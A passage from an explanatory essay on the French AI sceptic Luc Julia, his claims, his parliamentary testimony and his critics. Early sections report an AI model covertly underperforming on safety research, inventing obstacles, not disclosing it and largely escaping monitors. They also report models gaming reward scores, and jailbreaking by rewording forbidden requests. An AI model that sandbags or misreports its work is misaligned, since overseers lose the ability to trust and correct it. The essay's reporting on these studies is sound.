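Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is very pessimistic on both counts. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. Christiano helped to develop the methods he is criticising, so it is hard to dismiss him as a charlatan. His warning is still one expert's judgement,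 and the three-year date is much less certain than the mechanism he describes.

OpenAI published a concrete example the same month, after its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) compared matched programming tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

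OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. It thinks that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during trial-and-error training, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

This was a drop of six percentage points on programming tasks, which is far from a seizure of power. But it directly contradicts the hammer comparison, because nobody had asked for worse work and the people using the model mostly did not notice it. Julia could reply that the model had no intentions and only reproduced a statistical pattern. That may be true, but the safety research would suffer just as much.

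The best support for his calm comes from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that people did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. But it also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

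So Julia is probably right that no AI is about to take over, but METR's reason differs from his. His reason, that machines have no will, would hold however capable they became, while METR's, that they cannot yet do enough, weakens with each gain in capability. Julia can accept METR's reason and still be calm only if he is right that AGI will not arrive, and his latest version of that forecast covers only current approaches.

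### The dangers he accepts and the rules he wants

Julia does think AI can cause harm, including through misuse. His December 2025 talk covered "jailbreaking", which means rewording a forbidden request until a chatbot complies. He said that when ChatGPT came out, people could ask it how to make a bomb. Its makers then blocked such questions, but rewording them still gets past the block. He also warned that AI systems increasingly learn from text generated by other AI systems, so errors accumulate, and that their output can be close enough to existing works to provoke lawsuits.

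His concern about energy predates ChatGPT. In 2020 he complained to Welcome to the Jungle that AI had become "too easy", with engineers throwing data at processors, failing and trying again without feeling the heat, because the machines are out of sight in data centres. He expected regulation to become necessary eventually.

His numbers are again less reliable than his point. According to the notes of the 2025 talk, 10 to 30 ChatGPT requests use 1.5 litres of water, or 50 to 150 millilitres each. Google's estimate for a typical text request to its Gemini model, published in August 2025, was 0.26 millilitres. Companies have reason to count narrowly, and the person taking notes may have misheard, but a gap of at least 190 times needs explaining. Total water use is a better reason for concern. Julia put ChatGPT's monthly users at 900 million, and even a small amount per request adds up at that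 scale.

Confident errors are also a reason not to hand over one's judgement to a chatbot. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who is also sceptical about AGI, calls it a convenient fiction in NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*. His main worry, ahead of a takeover, is that people would leave most of their thinking to machines, with "very little room for human excellence".

Julia told Interactions that the law should cover both the tools companies may build and how people use them. But he finds the European Union's AI Act too general and fears that it will discourage innovation. The Act sorts applications by risk, banning some, such as social scoring, and imposing duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. As a counterexample, Julia cites facial recognition, which he considers unacceptable for mass surveillance but useful in reconstructive surgery. He would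 be delighted if the EU could grant an exception within a month, but he expects it to take three years.

The complaint about speed is reasonable, but the example is not a good one. The final Act already largely draws the distinction he asks for, since it bans particular uses of facial recognition rather than the technique itself. A surgeon's software would not be banned, but it would have to meet the rules for medical products.

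A larger gap in his own approach is that rules about acceptable tools and uses work when the design or the user shows a harmful purpose. They would not have caught GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, where the tool was legal and the users meant well. The AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble includes problems of control among them. A regulator who accepted Julia's view that a person always controls the tool would have little reason to ask for such assessments.

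## How was his skepticism received in France?

French journalists welcomed Julia's first book, and public bodies soon began asking for his advice. The sharpest public criticism came in the summer of 2025, after he testified before the French Senate. By then he had been a familiar expert for six years, so his critics also questioned how French institutions choose the people who explain AI to them.

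### The first welcome

In his radio piece of January 2019, Colombain called the book "décalé", roughly "offbeat", and meant it as a recommendation. Many French readers then knew AI through Laurent Alexandre, the physician and entrepreneur whose 2017 book *La guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences") warned that schools were not preparing children to compete with machines. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had already offered a sober reply in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), which attacked the idea of runaway machine intelligence. Julia probably had an advantage over an academic critic because he was connected with Siri and his thesis was short enough for a headline.

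The first official interest came within six months. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) is an assembly in which unions, employers and associations advise the French government and parliament. Its section for economic activities was planning work on AI, and CESE's *Questions à Luc JULIA* (2019), published on 23 July, presents an exchange with him as preparation for that work. The page introduces him as Samsung's vice-president for innovation and links to an article on the business site Journal du Net with the same title as his book. The exchange, which was not a formal hearing, shows that the council thought him worth consulting, but not that he influenced its work.

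### Allies after ChatGPT

Julia's standing rose after ChatGPT made AI a government priority. In September 2023 the government appointed him to its new AI commission, whose roughly fifteen members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French company Mistral AI. In its March 2024 report, the commission urged heavy public investment and predicted neither mass unemployment nor an automatic surge in growth. Its lack of alarm about jobs was consistent with Julia's outlook, but a joint report is poor evidence of what he contributed.

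Among prominent figures in AI, LeCun comes closest to agreeing with Julia. He too argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he dismisses fears of an AI takeover. But he expects machines to surpass people eventually through other methods, and he left Meta to found a company that is developing those methods. His skepticism is about language models, so it doesn't support the view that general AI is a fantasy.

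Some commentators also group Cédric Villani with Julia among those who see AI as powerful but controllable software. In Regards, however, Villani defines AI by the tasks it automates. That definition is compatible with Julia's dislike of hype, but not with his slogan that AI does not exist.

The French state has also made Julia a knight of the Legion of Honour and an officer of the National Order of Merit, according to his biography on Thinkers50, a site about management thinkers. Such honours give a speaker more authority with politicians, but they are not evidence that what he tells them is accurate.

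### The Senate hearing of 18 June 2025

The Senate's economic affairs committee invited Julia to a hearing on a Wednesday morning, a month after his second French book came out. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), the official notice to members, described him as the designer of Siri, a specialist in artificial intelligence and Renault's scientific director. A day later, the parliamentary television channel, Public Sénat, called him "the inventor of SIRI". Its *IA : "la question de l'impact environnemental est fondamentale"* included his visit in a programme that also covered Ukraine, the budget and the legal definition of rape. The title, which describes AI's environmental impact as "fundamental", suggests that the channel found this the most newsworthy part of the hearing.

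The committee deals with much of the economy. The day before Julia's hearing, its members were due to examine amendments to a planning and housing bill. Senators with that workload are unlikely to recognise a doubtful statistic about language models, and the procedure does little to help them. Unlike witnesses before a parliamentary commission of inquiry, those at an ordinary committee hearing do not testify under oath, and nobody is formally responsible for checking their figures afterwards. According to the notice, the hearing would be broadcast live and available on demand, so people outside the room could check the figures themselves.

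In November 2024, Parliament's science office, a joint body of deputies and senators, had already published a more balanced report on generative AI. The Sénat's summary describes the results of recent systems as having "unprecedented precision" and their applications as innumerable. It also covers their energy needs, biases and "hallucinations" (confident errors). Senators therefore did not need Julia to tell them that chatbots make mistakes. He could add a judgement about how much those mistakes matter, but he would need good numbers to support it.

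The committee had also heard from the other side of the industry when it received Mensch on 22 May of the previous year, according to the Sénat. Neither man was a disinterested judge of what language models can do, since Mensch sells them and Julia was promoting a new book that argued they are overrated.

### Monsieur Phi and the objection about how models work

Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher who runs the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, responded to the hearing that summer with a long, hostile video criticizing Julia's CV and his technical claims.

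Giraud sets out his own thesis about language models in *La Parole aux machines* ("Giving machines the floor"), a 480-page book published in 2025. In the review *Robots parleurs*, Anselin (2026) calls the book stimulating and ambitious and reports that it opens with the claim "We have lost the monopoly on language." According to Anselin's summary, the models seem to build an internal representation of the subject matter and do not repeat scraps of learned text at random. This is hard to reconcile with Julia's thesis that they only reproduce existing data.

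In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard and MIT published an experiment that tests this idea. They trained a small language model on written lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. A single move in Othello can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

1. After training, the model almost always proposed a legal next move. It made an illegal proposal about once in 10,000 attempts.
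2. The researchers then trained a second version without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still proposed legal moves in games with that opening, so it had not simply memorised games.
3. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first model's internal activity. It was wrong for fewer than 2% of squares.
4. Finally, they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour. The model's proposals changed to suit the altered board.

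The fourth step is the most important because without it, the board might have been a by-product that the probe could find but the model never used. The experiment tested a small model on one game, so it does not show that ChatGPT has an accurate picture of the world, let alone that it understands anything as a person does. But it refutes the common inference that a program trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can only reproduce sequences it has seen, and on this point Giraud has the stronger argument.

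### Where do 64% and 40% come from?

Julia also likes to give a single figure for ChatGPT's reliability. For some time he put its "relevance" at 64%, a number that appears to come from a study by Yejin Bang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the first version of their paper, from February 2023, ChatGPT averaged 64.33% accuracy across ten categories of reasoning, including spatial and mathematical problems.

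The number is therefore real, but it is an average over puzzles that researchers chose to test reasoning, not a measure of how often ChatGPT answers ordinary questions correctly. Many of the categories had only about 30 questions, and the model tested was the version available in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. By June 2025, when the number was used to judge ChatGPT, that version was more than two years out of date.

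The 40% error rate that Julia quoted in December 2025 matches the result of an audit published that September by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard takes ten false claims circulating online and puts each to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. ChatGPT repeated the falsehood in 12 of the 30 answers, or 40%. The audit is a useful test of resistance to propaganda, but every prompt concerns a known falsehood and a third of them imitate a propagandist. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how often ChatGPT errs when someone asks for a recipe or a summary of a contract.

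Other evidence shows that Julia's warning to check what a chatbot tells you was sound in 2025. That October, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported on about 3,000 answers that AI assistants had given to questions about the news. Professional journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, often in the sourcing. This result also covers only one kind of question, but it reflects normal use by people who want to know what happened. Julia was wrong, however, to turn the results of particular tests into a general error rate.

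### Water and energy

Julia said that 10 to 30 ChatGPT requests use 1.5 litres of water, or 50 to 150 millilitres each. His figure probably goes back to a 2023 paper by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3, an older model, used half a litre for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. At some point the half litre seems to have become 1.5 litres.

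The paper also helps to explain the huge gap between his number and Google's 0.26 millilitres for a typical Gemini text request. Li and colleagues counted the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, which Google left out. Google put the electricity for such a request at 0.24 watt-hours. At the American average in the paper, about 3.1 millilitres of water per watt-hour, the missing part is

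0.24 × 3.1 ≈ 0.74 millilitres,

which brings the total to about 1 millilitre. Even on this broader count, Julia's lowest figure is around 50 times too high for a typical short request to Gemini. ChatGPT may differ somewhat, but hardly by that much.

According to notes of the December talk published by the Paris school Franklin Paris, he also said that Google, apparently meaning its search engine, uses 10 to 1,000 times fewer resources than general-purpose generative AI. The factor of ten was a common estimate in 2023, when researchers compared about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request with 0.3 for a web search. The search figure came from Google in 2009, and the company's newer figure for Gemini is slightly lower. A factor in the hundreds is plausible only for heavy jobs such as making a video or running a programming agent for hours.

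The environmental question still matters. A paper on AI's environmental impact from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, draws on several hearings and describes data centres' high energy use, significant water use, supply chains for critical minerals and growing greenhouse-gas emissions. Those are effects of the whole industry. A legislator who wants to limit them needs to know where new data centres will be built and what will power them, and even a correct figure per request is of little use for that.

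### The CV, Libération and Julia's response

The attack on Julia's CV had some basis, because the record falls far short of supporting the title "inventor of Siri", but calling him a complete impostor went too far. The national daily Libération examined the accusations in August 2025 and, according to a second-hand summary of its fact-check, found the criticisms of both his CV and his technical claims partly exaggerated.

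That verdict seems right about the CV but is harder to accept for the numbers, because the 64% and the water figure do not mean what Julia says they mean. His critics would be exaggerating if they concluded that everything he says about errors and energy is false.

No point-by-point reply from Julia has come to light, but his talk that December gives some idea of how he took the criticism. He cited a newer reliability figure but still presented it as a general error rate, and he still used the 1.5 litres. These mistakes all make the machines look worse than they are, as did his figures on cats and on AlphaGo's energy use, and rounding for a lay audience would not produce errors in only one direction. It would be fair to say in his defence that lay audiences need a vivid number more than a precise one, and that the problems he describes are real. Unlike a lecture audience, however, a parliamentary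 committee may base laws on the numbers it hears.

### Alexandre's attack and the choice of experts

The criticism reached parliament on 7 April 2026, when a National Assembly fact-finding mission on AI heard Laurent Alexandre together with Olivier Babeau, an economist who runs a think tank. Alexandre told the deputies to "stop the denial" and criticized Julia by name as too reassuring. He argued that AI was no longer a simple assistant, that it already surpassed experts at some intellectual tasks, and that models such as Claude were better at programming than many people. He said politicians and students would make bad decisions about policy and careers if they kept underestimating AI.

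He was right about programming, but an upheaval in all intellectual professions is much less certain, since mistakes are harder to detect in most of them. Alexandre also had a position to defend, having published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop Studying") with Babeau the previous autumn.

Alexandre and Julia are similar witnesses in some ways. Both are fluent and well known, and both have written popular books with provocative titles, but neither made his name through research on language models. A committee that wants a lively hearing will naturally invite such people. But if it hears them separately, each can give his own numbers with nobody present who knows where they come from, and members have to choose between the two men by temperament.

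The science office works differently. On 2 April 2026, five days before Alexandre's appearance, it held a public hearing on where AI is going and which innovations suit which uses. The written record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), devotes more than 30 pages to it. Such a detailed record allows a specialist to find a wrong figure and send a correction, though it does not guarantee good testimony. Asking every witness to submit the study behind each statistic would take a committee almost no effort, and it would have exposed the problem with the 64% figure before anyone made a video about it.

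Julia still appears in the media despite the dispute. In November 2026 AgoraVox, a French site where members of the public publish their own articles and interviews, introduced him as a recognised expert on AI with a CV "as long as your arm".
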